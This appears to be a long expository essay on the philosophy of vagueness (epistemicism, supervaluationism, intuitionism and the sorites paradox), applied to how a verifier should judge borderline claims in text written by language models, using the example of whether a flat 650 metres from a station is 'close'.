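# Epistemicism about vagueness and the limits of verifying machine-written claims

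## What is a borderline claim, and what does a verifier have to decide about it?

Epistemicism is a theory in the philosophy of language about vague words such as "tall", "bald" and "close". Epistemicists hold that each of these words has an exact boundary, down to the single hair or the fraction of a metre, and that nobody can know where it lies. This matters for checking whether written claims are true, because ordinary prose is full of vague words. Suppose a language model writes a housing report for a renter that says "The flat is close to the station", and the context makes clear that this means close on foot. If a checker measures the walking route at 650 metres, is the sentence true?

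It clearly would be at 100 metres and clearly would not be at five kilometres. At 650 metres a competent speaker of English may well hesitate, and more facts about the flat do not help, because the checker already knows the distance, the route and who will be walking it.

A vague word has borderline cases, in which it neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply, even to someone who knows all the other facts. Its cut-off is the exact point at which it stops applying, if there is one. For a flat described as "close" for walkers, the cut-off would be a particular distance. Philosophers agree fairly widely that vagueness is linked to borderline cases, but they disagree about whether vague words have cut-offs.

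### Vagueness, ambiguity and missing data

In everyday speech "vague" often means unspecific. *VEX-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for misinformation written by language models, uses the word this way. Its rubric scores articles from 1 to 5 for checkability and groups "vague rhetoric" with pure opinion, as material a fact-checker cannot check. The sentence about the flat is different because a fact-checker can measure the distance, and at most distances the measurement settles whether the sentence is true.

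Being unspecific is closer to what philosophers call generality. "The flat is within two kilometres of the station" is general because it covers both a flat next door and one twenty minutes' walk away, but measuring the distance settles whether it is true. "Close" is ambiguous because it can also mean airless, and a writer can remove the ambiguity by stating which sense is meant. Stating the intended sense does not remove vagueness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* entry points out that a speaker may declare that "child" meant a young person and not somebody's offspring, but cannot make it literally mean "anyone under eighteen" just by intending it. Listeners would take that as a special use of the word for a special purpose.

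The philosopher Kit Fine (1975), in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic*, distinguishes vagueness, ambiguity and generality using invented words for numbers. Suppose that a number is "nice" if it is greater than 15 and not "nice" if it is less than 13, and that the word has no further meaning. Then nothing settles whether 13, 14 and 15 are "nice", and the word is vague. If "nice" instead has two complete definitions, "greater than 15" and "greater than 14", they conflict over 15, and the word is ambiguous because it has too much meaning rather than too little. If "nice" just means "greater than 15", it is general and has no borderline cases. The example is a little neater than ordinary vagueness, since its unsettled region starts and stops at exact numbers, whereas nobody can name the metre at which "close" starts to become doubtful. Fine's description of vagueness as a deficiency of meaning also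 favours one side of the later debate, since an epistemicist would say that the meaning of "close" is complete.

Égré (2026), in *Vagueness*, an encyclopedia entry for cognitive scientists, classes the vagueness of words as a form of ambiguity. The readings of a vague word are very near each other, such as "taller than 185 cm" and "taller than 186 cm", while the two readings of "bat" are unrelated. The label matters little here. A person who writes "close" has usually not settled on any one of the nearby readings, so asking the writer to pick one will not recover what the sentence meant.

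A checker needs to distinguish borderline cases from missing data. Mahtani (2018), in *Vagueness*, imagines a table with the measured height of every male undergraduate at a university. Some of the students are clearly tall, some clearly are not, and some remain hard to classify even though we know their heights. It is different if we want to know which students meet the basketball team's height rule, and the rule may be 183 cm or 184 cm but nobody has told us which. Then we lack a fact that the coach could supply. The same contrast applies to the flat. If the letting agency had a house rule for "close" that the checker had not seen, one phone call would settle whether the flat met it.

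Many cases that look borderline can be settled by a better test. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry gives the example of a mother who cannot tell by looking whether her son is obese. She calculates his body mass index, which settles many such cases but not all, and then turns to a weight-for-height chart, which also leaves some undecided. The boy is an absolute borderline case only if no possible method of inquiry could settle the question. The flat that looked doubtful on the map is still doubtful after the distance has been measured with a wheel.

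Mahtani takes the basketball example to show that, intuitively, "tall" has no sharp boundary, known or unknown, so ignorance is not our problem with the word. Most people start with this intuition, but epistemicists reject it. They hold that the hard cases among the students are also cases of ignorance, though no coach could remove it.

### Moving the flat one metre at a time

Vagueness would be a minor nuisance if it did not also produce a paradox. The Greek philosopher Eubulides usually gets the credit for it, in the fourth century BC, and it takes its name, the sorites, from the Greek word for a heap. His question was how many grains make one. With the flat, the argument has two premises:

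1. A flat 100 metres from the station is close to it.
2. For any number n, if a flat n metres from the station is close to it, then so is a flat n + 1 metres away.

The second premise is the tolerance principle for "close", that a tiny change in distance never affects whether the word applies. It is hard to reject, because no walker cares about one metre. But with n = 100, the two premises imply that a flat at 101 metres is close. Applying the second premise again, with n = 101, gives the same result for a flat at 102 metres. After 4,900 such steps, each an elementary inference, we conclude that a flat five kilometres away is close to the station.

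The argument also runs in the other direction. A flat at five kilometres is not close, and one metre less cannot make the difference, so by repeated steps a flat at 100 metres is not close either. The obvious premise to reject is the tolerance principle. But in ordinary logic, denying it means asserting that for some number n, a flat at n metres is close and a flat at n + 1 metres is not. That looks like a cut-off, which seemed incredible to begin with.

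The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* entry describes a version without premises, the "forced march", which is closer to what a checker actually does. Someone shows the checker a series of flats, each a metre further out than the last, and asks each time whether the flat is close. A checker who says "close" at 100 metres and "not close" at five kilometres has to change the answer somewhere, even if the first change is only from "yes" to "I can't say". Where the answer changes is a fact about that checker on that day, but it may not correspond to anything in the meaning of "close".

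Two of the leading answers to the paradox give opposite accounts of the flat at 650 metres. Epistemicists keep bivalence, the principle that every statement is either true or false. So they hold that the sentence about the flat is true or false, though nobody can tell which, and that the tolerance principle fails at a specific metre that nobody can identify. They accept this startling consequence largely to keep classical logic unchanged.

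The other answer is that the sentence falls into a truth-value gap, which is to say that it is neither true nor false. Supervaluationism, which Fine's paper set out, is the main theory of this kind. It works with precisifications, the admissible ways of making a vague word exact: a statement is true if it is true on every precisification, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the admissible cut-offs for "close" run from 500 to 800 metres. A flat at 300 metres is then close on all of them, and the claim about it is true. The flat at 650 metres is close on some and not on others, so the claim about it has no truth value. (The tolerance principle comes out false here too, since every precisification has a cut-off somewhere.)

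Other theories exist, including one on which truth comes in degrees between 0 and 1. But the dispute over whether a borderline claim has a hidden truth value or none matters most to a checker, because it determines whether there is a right answer to miss.

### What a verifier does

A verifier is a person or program that takes a claim and accepts it, rejects it or withholds a verdict. It is sound if it accepts only true claims, and complete if it accepts every true claim. In lecture slides on program analysis, Smaragdakis writes soundness as the implication that if the analysis claims P, then P, and completeness as the converse. Either property alone is of little use, because a verifier can be sound by withholding a verdict on every claim, or complete by accepting every claim.

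Programs that check formal proofs typically ensure soundness but not completeness. Philipp's *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes a system in which AI agents write all the code and proofs, and an answer counts only if a small checker accepts a certificate for it. In one example, the claim is that two statements, x and y, cannot satisfy all four of these conditions: x or y is true; x is true or y is false; x is false or y is true; x or y is false. The certificate has two steps. If x were false, the first condition would make y true and the second would make it false, so x is true. But if x is true, the third condition makes y true, which violates the fourth. Each step names the earlier lines it relies on, so the checker only has to confirm that the step follows from them. If the checker accepts the certificate, the claim holds relative to a fixed formal specification. If it rejects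 the certificate, nothing follows about the claim. The checker may reject a valid certificate, which Philipp counts as a loss of coverage, not of soundness.

A case can fall exactly at the limit of a formal standard without being borderline. Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte (2026), in *Keel*, built a proof checker for the part of the Linux kernel that determines whether a small program is safe to run. Their example is a program that fills an 800-byte stretch of memory in two parts, and the second part may end exactly at byte 800. The condition is "at most 800", and a 33-step proof shows that the program meets it. A program that could reach byte 801 would fail just as clearly.

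Gottlob Frege, the founder of modern logic, thought that we could not use logic without this kind of exactness. MacFarlane's *Indeterminacy as Indecision* (2020) quotes at length an 1896 letter in which Frege wrote that logic can recognise only sharply delimited concepts, that everyday languages are not made for conducting proofs, and that their defects were his main reason for inventing a special notation. MacFarlane finds this position too severe, because it would prevent us from applying logic in most of the sciences, or even to the step from "Telly Savalas was a bald actor" to "Telly Savalas was bald".

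Someone who checks ordinary prose cannot use Frege's solution, because they have to judge claims by the ordinary meaning of words like "close", "warm" and "affordable". In *The Pitfalls of Defining Hallucination*, van Deemter (2024) asks how to tell whether text that software generates from data is faithful to the data. If the data give a temperature above 22 degrees Celsius, "The temperature is above 21 degrees" follows, but it is less clear whether "It's a warm day" does. Van Deemter doubted that the inference software of the time could handle such questions.

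One of the schemes that van Deemter reviews sorts a machine-written statement by whether its source supports it, contradicts it or does neither. The third class is for statements on which the source has no information, as when a restaurant is described as vegetarian and the data cover only its Italian food and low prices. The claim that the flat is close does not fit this class, because the source gives the relevant fact, a distance of 650 metres, but that fact does not settle whether the flat is close. So a verifier may withhold a verdict either because evidence is missing or because the case is borderline, and it is worth going back for more data only when evidence is missing.

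Tests of automatic fact-checkers tend to blur this. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) collected 1,749 examples from 14 benchmarks that test whether a document supports a statement. They found 159 of these (9.1%) to be ambiguous, and traced just under a third of the 159 to language. That group includes both words with several meanings and claims that are "inherently vague or open-ended", so the study does not show how common borderline claims are. It probably also understates the problem, because an earlier filter had removed some 42% of the raw examples after a language model judged their statements ambiguous or impossible to verify. The task also allows only two verdicts, "attributable" and "not attributable", so a verifier must either endorse the claim about the flat or put it in the same category as false claims.

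A proof checker could replace the prose checker if "close" were defined as "at most 700 metres", and the flat would then pass by arithmetic. But somebody has to choose the 700, and no proof can show that the choice is right. *SWE-Proof* (2026), which tests whether language models can fix software faults and prove the fixes correct, states that there can be no guarantee that a formal specification matches what people meant in ordinary language. Philipp's system leaves that judgement to a human reader. With "close" the difficulty is more than a risk of mistranslation, since 600 and 800 would have been equally defensible and would have given different verdicts on some flats.

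So at 650 metres the verifier has only the English word and a good measurement to go on, and the cautious choice is to withhold a verdict. If the epistemicists are right, the verifier has failed to give a correct answer that existed, whereas if the supervaluationists are right, there was no correct answer to give. Does it help the verifier if the claim about the flat is true or false but nobody can find out which?

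## Why think that vague words have sharp boundaries?

Hidden truth values can matter to a verifier only if borderline claims have truth values. Even epistemicists grant that such truth values are intuitively implausible, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* entry notes, but they think every alternative has worse problems.

### From the Stoics to Williamson

Chrysippus, a Stoic philosopher of the third century BC, may have been the first epistemicist. Timothy Williamson, whose book *Vagueness* (1994) is the most thorough modern defence of the view, claims him as a forerunner. Chrysippus held that every proposition is true or false. In his day the sorites was a game of questions ("Are two few? Are three few?"). If each question corresponds to a proposition, then on his view each has a right answer, and at some point the right answer changes from yes to no.

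In *Chrysippus and the Epistemic Theory of Vagueness*, Bobzien (2002) thinks this reading is wrong. The Stoics applied bivalence to propositions, and they allowed that some grammatical sentences express no proposition. Chrysippus thought that once a man has died, "This one is dead" no longer expresses a proposition, although anybody can still utter the words. He could have treated "51 are few" in the same way. The evidence is thin on both sides, since his scrolls on the sorites are lost and we have only a sentence or two of his own and three short passages by opponents. His practical advice has survived, which was to stop answering some time before the questions reach numbers that are obviously many.

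The modern history of epistemicism starts with James Cargile in 1969 and Richmond Campbell in 1974, followed by Roy Sorensen's 1988 book and Williamson's work in the 1990s. Wright (1994), in *The Epistemic Conception of Vagueness*, remarks that the view would hardly seem better than a superstition if Sorensen and Williamson had not set out to give reasons for believing in the cut-offs and to explain why we cannot find them. Williamson's explanation is that we can know which side of a cut-off a case lies on only if the case is far enough from it, and he calls the required distance a margin for error. This explanation does not give us a reason to believe in cut-offs. As Wright (2019) points out in *Intuitionism and the Sorites Paradox*, it shows at most that we could not locate a cut-off if there were one.

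### The last close flat

The simplest reason to believe in a cut-off is a proof in classical logic. For walkers to the station, it goes like this:

1. A flat at 100 metres is close.
2. A flat at 5,000 metres is not close.
3. Suppose that there is no last close flat, meaning no number n such that a flat at n metres is close and a flat at n + 1 metres is not.
4. If a flat at 4,999 metres were close, then by line 2 it would be a last close flat, which line 3 rules out. So a flat at 4,999 metres is not close.
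5. The same reasoning applies to 4,998 metres, then to 4,997, and eventually to 100. So a flat at 100 metres is not close, which contradicts line 1.
6. So line 3 is false: it is not the case that there is no last close flat.
7. So there is a last close flat.

Bobzien and Rumfitt, in *Intuitionism and the Modal Logic of Vagueness*, give this proof for a hundred tubes of paint that run from red to orange, with neighbours that look exactly alike. Its only premises are that the word clearly applies at one end of the series and clearly does not apply at the other. It does not assume the tolerance principle or any theory of meaning. The proof shows only that there is at least one place where a close flat stands next to one that is not close. To show that there is exactly one, we have to add that whenever a flat is close, so is any nearer flat.

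Sorensen gives another argument for a threshold. Two clones start out short and grow at the same rate, but one starts slightly earlier. It seems that whoever starts first must finish first, so the first clone becomes tall while the second is still not tall. The head start can be as small as we like, and so can the difference in their heights at that moment, so "tall" must have an exact threshold. Wright replies that the rule about finishing first holds for processes with an exact end, such as the evaporation of water from a bowl, which ends when no water is left. Becoming tall has an exact end only if "tall" already has an exact threshold, so the example does not independently support one.

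The proof about the flats is harder to resist, but it does not establish epistemicism by itself, because supervaluationists also accept line 7. On their view, it is true that some metre is the last, because every precisification of "close" has a cut-off. But no metre is the last on every precisification, so it is not true of any particular metre that it is the last. Supervaluationists hold that "close" would have a sharp boundary only if this were true of some particular metre. Many people find this evasive, since "there is a last close flat" ordinarily means that some particular flat is the last. But the position is consistent, and epistemicists need bivalence to rule it out.

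### Williamson's argument for bivalence

Williamson has an argument that nobody can consistently call a claim neither true nor false. It uses two principles, which Dorr (2005), in *Williamson on Epistemicism*, a set of seminar notes, states as follows:

- (T) If an utterance says that P, it is true if and only if P.
- (F) If an utterance says that P, it is false if and only if not P.

Suppose that somebody says that the flat at 650 metres is close, and let P be that the flat is close.

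1. Assume that the utterance is neither true nor false.
2. Since it is not true, (T) gives: not P.
3. Since it is not false, (F) gives: not not P.
4. So not P and not not P, which is a contradiction.

We must therefore reject the assumption in line 1, whatever the claim. This shows only that we cannot deny bivalence in a particular case. To assert bivalence, we need the law of excluded middle (either P or not P). If P, the utterance is true by (T), and if not P, it is false by (F).

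Gap theorists reject (T), at least in the form that the argument needs. If the claim about the flat has no truth value, then "The utterance is true" is false, but "The flat is close" is neither true nor false, so the two sides of (T) do not match. Wright suggests that a gap theorist can still accept a weak "if and only if", which requires only that each side is true whenever the other is. But the weak version does not allow the step in line 2, from "the utterance is not true" to "the flat is not close".

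Pelletier and Stainton (2003), in *On 'the Denial of Bivalence is Absurd'*, show that much also depends on what "not" means if a claim can be neither true nor false. In what logicians call choice negation, "not P" has no truth value when P has none. In exclusion negation, "not P" is true whenever P is false or has no truth value.

| "The flat is close" | "The utterance is true" | "The flat is not close" (choice) | "The flat is not close" (exclusion) |
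|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | false | false |
| neither | false | neither | true |
| false | false | true | true |

The middle row shows that the gap theorist avoids the contradiction with either kind of negation. With choice negation, line 2 of Williamson's argument moves from a truth to something that is not true. With exclusion negation, line 2 holds but line 3 fails, because the utterance is not false and yet "The flat is not close" is true.

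Williamson answers that (T) needs only the obvious defence. If the flat is close, that is enough to make an utterance of "the flat is close" true, so how could the utterance fail to be true unless the flat is not close? Allowing a gap between truth and falsity does restrict what a checker can infer. Supervaluationists let a checker who has established that the flat is close infer that the claim is true, but they cannot let the checker infer "the flat is not close" from "the claim is not true". The Stanford Encyclopedia's *Vagueness* entry lists contraposition, the rule behind that second inference, among several classical rules that they have to give up. But Williamson's question is decisive only for someone who already thinks that "close" has a sharp boundary, which is the point in dispute. Pelletier and Stainton conclude that denying bivalence is tricky and complicated but not incoherent,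 which seems right.

Wright thinks that opponents of epistemicism should not have accepted truth-value gaps. If one competent speaker says that the flat at 650 metres is just about close and another says that it isn't quite, we do not normally think that either is mistaken. But both would be mistaken if the claim had no truth value. So Wright treats a borderline case as left open, which is consistent with either verdict. He expresses this with the word "definitely", so that the flat is neither definitely close nor definitely not close. It does not follow from "not definitely close" that the flat is not close, so Williamson's contradiction does not arise.

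Williamson asks what being definitely thin could add to being thin. Wright tentatively answers that if something is definitely red, anyone who looks at it and judges otherwise must be affected by some fault, such as bad light, poor eyesight or a misunderstanding of the word, that would make us distrust their opinion even before we heard it. In a borderline case, two people can disagree without any such fault. Wright notes that an epistemicist can accept all of this and add that one of the two is right. So bivalence is an extra hypothesis that the familiar features of borderline cases do not establish.

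The remaining argument is that we would lose too much by giving up classical logic and semantics. Pelletier and Stainton find an early version of it in Cargile. Williamson holds that classical logic and semantics are far ahead of their rivals in "simplicity, power, past success, and integration with theories in other domains". He adds that it would be sensible to keep them, and epistemicism with them, even if we could not find the flaw in some objections. Pelletier and Stainton reply that epistemicism has complications of its own. It requires facts about words that no speaker could know. And if the exact meaning of a word shifts as people's use of it shifts, then for all we know "close" has changed its meaning between the premises of an argument and its conclusion. We would keep classical logic, but we could never be sure that we were applying it correctly or that the argument was valid.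 This is probably the best argument that epistemicists have, but its strength depends on how serious these complications are.

### Ignorance without bivalence

Dorr points out that even if gap theorists are right, we can still argue that a verifier who withholds a verdict at 650 metres is ignorant of something, because the argument does not need to mention truth. Either the flat is close or it is not. We do not know that it is close, and we do not know that it is not. So either it is close and we do not know it, or it is not close and we do not know that, and in both cases there is something we do not know.

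This argument needs excluded middle but not bivalence for utterances. Supervaluationists accept excluded middle, since "Either the flat is close or it is not" is true on every precisification, so they seem bound to agree that the verifier is ignorant of something. Presumably they would treat this as they treat the last close flat, and say it is true that the verifier is missing something, but there is no particular fact that the verifier is missing. The contrast between a hidden truth value and a gap is therefore less clear than it looked. To deny outright that we are ignorant, one has to give up excluded middle, or perhaps bivalence for propositions, which are what utterances express.

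### Declining the final step

Intuitionists give up excluded middle as a general law. Intuitionism began as the view that, in mathematics, we may assume a statement is true or false only if we have a guarantee that somebody could prove or refute it. Hilary Putnam suggested in 1983 that the same logic might suit vague words, and Wright has developed the idea.

The intuitionist accepts the proof about the flats as far as line 6, and so agrees that the tolerance principle is false and that it is false that there is no last close flat. But the step from line 6 to line 7 removes a double negation, which intuitionistic logic does not generally allow. So the intuitionist neither asserts nor denies that there is a last close flat. The intuitionist also neither asserts nor denies bivalence, since denying it leads to Williamson's contradiction and nothing requires anyone to assert it.

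Wright illustrates how intuitionism differs from epistemicism with a hundred soldiers lined up by height, from six foot six down to five foot six. We have to judge by eye whether each is at least five foot ten. We will be confident at both ends and hesitant in the middle, and we may contradict each other or ourselves. An epistemicist thinks our trouble with vague words is like this: there is a real boundary, and we hesitate because we can't tell exactly where it is. The intuitionist agrees that vagueness consists in this pattern of judgement, but sees no reason to think there is a boundary as well. A tape measure would settle which soldiers are at least five foot ten, whereas with "close" we have already measured the distance and still hesitate.

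Wright's original argument against assuming excluded middle for vague words starts from the thought that somebody who looks properly at a patch in good light can know that it is yellow if it is, and that it is not yellow if it isn't. If every patch is also either yellow or not, it follows that somebody could find out whether any given patch is yellow. We have no guarantee that this is possible for borderline patches, so we are not entitled to assume excluded middle.

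Wright has come to doubt this argument. It conflicts with Williamson's margin for error and with the widespread view that nobody can know the answer in a borderline case. Wright isn't certain of that view either. An imagined "Steady Freddy" has normal eyesight and a normal grasp of the word "yellow", and he consistently judges a certain shade yellow when the rest of us waver. Wright thinks it would be harsh to say that Freddy doesn't know. But if we suspend judgement on whether something can be yellow without our being able to know it, the argument against excluded middle fails, and Wright turns instead to explaining the meaning of vague statements by the conditions under which we can know them.

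Michael Dummett, the leading defender of intuitionism in philosophy, admired Wright's solution, but his admiration was "clouded by a persistent doubt whether it is correct". He wanted an account of meaning that would show why intuitionistic logic was the right one. Bobzien and Rumfitt try to meet this demand without a full theory of meaning, by translating intuitionistic statements into classical ones with the phrase "it is clearly the case that". Their translation turns "The flat is close or it is not" into "Either the flat is clearly close, or it is clear that it is not clearly close". A classical logician can see why logic alone does not guarantee the translated statement, but the translation may not capture what ordinary speakers mean by "or" and "not". If the intuitionists are right, a verifier judging whether a flat at 650 metres is close should assume neither that there is a right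 answer nor that there is none.

### Why the tolerance principle seems true

Epistemicists, supervaluationists and intuitionists all reject the tolerance principle. George Boolos observed that there is reason to reject it apart from the paradox, because it implies outright that if a flat 100 metres away is close, so is one five kilometres away. Graff (1997) insists in *The Phenomena of Vagueness* that we also need to know why the principle attracts us so strongly, and why nobody can point to the step at which it fails.

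One suggestion is that we hear "One more metre makes no difference" as a loose generalisation that allows exceptions, just as we still accept "People have ten toes" after learning that somebody has eleven. This fits people who are new to the paradox, but it fits less well with students of logic, who know that the principle allows no exceptions and still find it compelling.

Epistemicists can also appeal to small chances. Suppose the cut-off for "close" is equally likely to lie at any of 300 metres. Then the chance that a given metre makes the difference is one in 300, and we are nearly always right to ignore it. The paradox comes from treating that chance as zero 300 times in a row. Diana Raffman's more psychological explanation is that we always classify two neighbouring cases alike when we consider them together. That may well be true, but it doesn't cover cases that we consider one at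 a time. Williamson has more recently blamed a "persistence heuristic", roughly a habit of assuming that small changes leave things as they are.

The most useful explanation for epistemicists comes from Patrick Greenough's 2003 distinction between tolerance and epistemic tolerance. Tolerance concerns the word itself, and means that a metre never affects whether a flat is close. Epistemic tolerance concerns what we know. In Greenough's formulation, quoted in Watson's *Vagueness: Two Myths* (2026), we never both know that the answer is yes in one case and know that it is no in a neighbouring case. This is very plausible and does not lead to a paradox. If we know that a flat at 500 metres is close, it follows only that we do not know that a flat at 501 metres is not close. It does not follow that the flat at 501 metres is close, so the chain of reasoning stops after one step.

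Someone who confuses the two will take our failure to find a boundary as proof that there isn't one. Clearing up the confusion removes a serious objection to epistemicism, but it isn't evidence for a boundary, since an intuitionist or a supervaluationist can accept epistemic tolerance too.

Sorensen has tried to draw a stronger conclusion from the failure of tolerance. Sorites arguments about "short man" can use height steps of different sizes. If each step adds ten metres, the premise that a step makes no difference is obviously false. If it is false for steps of n millimetres, it seems that it must also be false for steps of n − 1 millimetres. So it is false for steps of one millimetre, and no change is too small to matter. Anyone who stops the argument partway has to accept an exact smallest step that matters, which is another kind of hidden boundary. But as Wright says, this is a problem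 only for people who equate vagueness with tolerance, and the main rivals of epistemicism already deny that they are the same.

### Bivalence without a single cut-off

Watson thinks epistemicists have conceded too much to their critics. Watson keeps bivalence and agrees that nobody can know the answer in a borderline case, but denies that there is one point where a vague word stops applying. Watson's model is a wall that shades from black to white, printed entirely in dots that are each either black or white. There is no place where the black stops, because the two colours are mixed in the grey region. If we make the dots infinitely small, no magnifying glass will find an edge.

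For the flat, this means that around 650 metres some exact distances count as close and others do not, mixed as finely as you like, with the proportion of close ones falling as the distance grows. We cannot know which kind the flat's distance is, because distances of the other kind surround it. Watson argues that meaning depends on use and that people use vague words erratically in borderline cases, so we should expect the words to apply erratically there too. (Every epistemicist has the problem of explaining how use could settle where a word applies at all.) The view is attractive because it lets Watson agree with common sense that there is no shortest tall person.

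The model breaks the rule that if a flat is close, any nearer flat is close too, other things being equal. This is a serious drawback, because most people would sooner give up the tolerance principle than this rule. Watson also has to explain what makes one distance close and an almost identical one not close, and proposes a test based on an imaginary jury of ideally competent speakers. A claim is false under this test if the jury would agree that it is false, and true otherwise. As it stands, the test cannot be right, because if the jury split over both "The flat is close" and "The flat is not close", both would be true. The test would have to apply to only one claim in each such pair, and it is not obvious how to choose which one.

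Scattering also fails to remove the consequence that people found incredible. The classical proof still applies to any actual list of flats, ordered by distance, that starts with a close one and ends with one that is not, so somewhere on the list a close flat comes just before one that is not close. Watson's model allows this to happen many times, whereas on the usual version of epistemicism it happens once. Her model also makes the hidden truth values less informative. If a checker somehow learned that a flat at 700 metres was close, they could accept the claim about the flat at 650 on the usual version, but on Watson's version the discovery would not help them assess that claim.

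## What could fix a boundary that nobody drew?

When a boundary is exact, somebody has usually chosen it. *The Use of Vague Language in Law and Adjudication* (Endicott, 1997) discusses an Ontario regulation that forbids taking a bullfrog whose shinbone is shorter than five centimetres. Somebody chose that length, perhaps to avoid writing "large bullfrog", but nobody has chosen a distance for "close". If the word nevertheless stops applying to flats at, say, 643 metres, what makes it stop there rather than at 642?

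The most common objection to epistemicism is that our use of words doesn't seem to fix sharp boundaries. Words mean what they do because of how people use them, and people's use of "close" is unsteady in borderline cases. In his 1902 dictionary definition of "vague", which the Stanford Encyclopedia's *Vagueness* entry quotes, Charles Sanders Peirce says the uncertainty arises because "the speaker's habits of language were indeterminate". Wright treats competent speakers' freedom to disagree about such cases as essential to vagueness. Williamson states the objection fairly, saying that critics accuse him of supposing that "the meanings of our words draw lines where our use of them does not" (quoted in Hiller's *Vagueness and Normativity*, 2005).

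### From use to meaning

Williamson holds that meaning supervenes on use, which means that there can be no difference in what a word means without some difference in how people use it. Use here is the whole pattern of what speakers say and would say, across a community and a great range of situations. Nobody can survey all that, and meaning may depend on it in a way that is, in his phrase, "unsurveyably chaotic". We therefore have no recipe for calculating the cut-off from the pattern. There could still be a cut-off, because a process can have a definite result that nobody can work out.

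A toy model shows how speakers could fix a boundary that none of them drew. Suppose that each of 1,001 speakers has a maximum distance at which they would call a flat "close", and that the meaning of "close" follows the majority. The cut-off is then the greatest distance at which at least 501 of them would say "close", which might be 643 metres. Nobody chose that cut-off, and finding it would take an enormous survey, but it is exact.

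Real speakers are less consistent, and Williamson does not propose a majority rule or any other. If the word in the model followed a 60% majority instead, the cut-off would probably be nearer the station, but his reply doesn't explain what makes one rule the right one. Nor does it explain whose use counts, such as whether to include children or people still learning English. Supervenience doesn't settle either question. Rosanna Keefe compares it to the requirement that identical exam scripts get identical marks, which doesn't determine the pass mark.

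Williamson's best defence is that everyone has this problem. Nobody has a working method for deriving a word's meaning from its use, even when the word's vagueness isn't at issue. Schiffer, in *Expression-Meaning and Vagueness*, argues that no existing theory of what gives expressions their meaning can accommodate vague ones. Supervaluationists need use to pick out only a range of cut-offs, but as Hiller says, they then have to explain why it is exactly that range, which could be harder than explaining a single cut-off. This is a good reply to anyone who demands a method from epistemicists alone, but a weaker one to someone who thinks the facts available to fix meaning are too few to determine an exact cut-off by any method.

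Williamson (1996) argues in *What makes it a heap?* that much of the resistance to epistemicism comes from assuming that all truths are accessible from other truths. For "close", this would mean that anyone who knew the distances and all the facts about usage could work out which flats are close. I don't see that we have justified this assumption. But dropping it only leaves open the possibility of a hidden boundary and gives us no positive reason to expect one.

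Hiller thinks Williamson's case is stronger than his rivals', but he does not accept hidden boundaries. On his reading, Williamson has shown only that if a word like "heap" has truth conditions, nobody can know exactly what they are. Hiller finds it more plausible that there are no heaps than that unknowable laws connect heaps with grains of sand. He softens this by allowing speakers to choose boundaries where the facts do not settle them. By the same reasoning, no flat would be close to a station until somebody chose a standard. That is a serious drawback, even if it avoids an unknowable cutoff at some exact distance.

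Some philosophers question the premise that meaning depends on use. According to Hiller, Sorensen holds that the meaning of a vague word depends on the objects and properties it refers to, not on how people use it. Stephen Kearns and Ofra Magidor have attacked the more general assumption that facts about meaning supervene on facts of other kinds. *Semantic Supervenience* (Gasparri 2021) defends that assumption. If Kearns and Magidor are right, the objection to epistemicism loses its premise, but we have even less idea why "close" should stop applying at 643 metres.

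Endicott tries to show that use could not produce an exact line. Suppose the boundary of a word is a kind of social choice, combining many speakers' preferences. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining people's rankings of three or more options can meet a short list of reasonable conditions, one of which is that no single person dictates the result. Endicott concludes that a boundary chosen in this way cannot have a precise location. This doesn't seem to follow for "close", because Arrow's theorem is about methods that must work for every possible set of rankings. If each of the 1,001 speakers has a favourite cut-off and likes others less the further they are from it, the middle favourite will never lose a majority vote against another cut-off. The theorem is a more serious problem for "bald", where the number, thickness and arrangement of the hairs all count and speakers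 may weigh them differently.

### Small changes in use

In the toy model, the cut-off could move if a single speaker in the middle became slightly stricter. Williamson thinks that real vague words are sensitive in a similar way. John Hawthorne calls this semantic plasticity. Yli-Vakkuri (2016) explains in *Epistemicism and modality* that a sentence is semantically plastic if it would have meant something else had people's overall use of its words been very slightly different. The flat stays at 650 metres, but the meaning of "close" varies, so the same English sentence could be true given one pattern of use and false given another. Williamson needs plasticity to explain why nobody can know the cut-off.

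The plasticity of meaning does not follow from its supervenience on use. Hiller points out that several patterns of use might fix the same meaning, just as different vote counts would elect the same mayor. In *The instability of vague terms*, Mahtani (2004) notes that several theorists would not accept that vague words are unstable, but argues that this doesn't give them a good objection to Williamson.

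Natural divisions in the world, as well as our use of a word, might help fix what the word means. David Lewis held that some properties are more natural than others and therefore more eligible to be what a word means. This explains "gold" well. People have often mistaken other yellow metals for gold, but the word still stands for one element, because the element is a real division in nature that lies close to how they used the word. There is no such division near our use of "close", since nothing in nature separates 642 metres from 643. *Vague so untrue* similarly holds that many colour properties equally deserve to be what "red" expresses, even when we consider naturalness and causal links as well as use.

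Eligibility would also make it harder for Williamson to explain our ignorance of the boundary. His explanation relies on "close" being plastic, so that small changes in usage would shift its meaning. A distance eligible enough to fix the meaning would tend to hold it in place through such changes, so the more eligibility helps to fix the boundary, the weaker his explanation becomes.

*The Inscrutability of Reference* (Williams 2005) develops a different account, interpretationism, on which words have the meanings that the best theory of the language assigns them. If that theory included a boundary, nobody would need to have drawn it. But a theory that put the cut-off at 642 metres would presumably fit what people say as well as one that put it at 643, and would be no more complicated. Unless something else makes one of them better, there is no single best theory to fix the boundary.

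### Falsehood as the default

The facts about use might favour calling a flat close exactly as much as they favour withholding the word. Williamson thinks such a tie leaves the flat outside the boundary, because truth and falsity are not symmetrical. On his view, a claim with a definite content is false if nothing makes it true, although we tend to assume that something also has to make it false.

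In *Epistemicism, Parasites, and Vague Names*, Weatherson (2003) describes how this can become a general "parasitic" strategy. The epistemicist accepts a rival's account of which claims our use of words makes true, then counts every other claim as false. If the strategy works, any rival explanation of how words get their meaning also gives epistemicists one.

Applied to the flat, the strategy leaves no hidden truth value. Suppose again that the admissible cut-offs for "close" run from 500 to 800 metres. The supervaluationist counts the claim as true up to 500 metres, so the parasitic epistemicist must put the cut-off at 500. The claim about the flat at 650 metres is then false, and a verifier who recognised the flat as borderline could simply reject it. Adding that the 500 is itself vague doesn't help much, because 650 is well inside the doubtful region. The default is more believable as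 a way of breaking exact ties.

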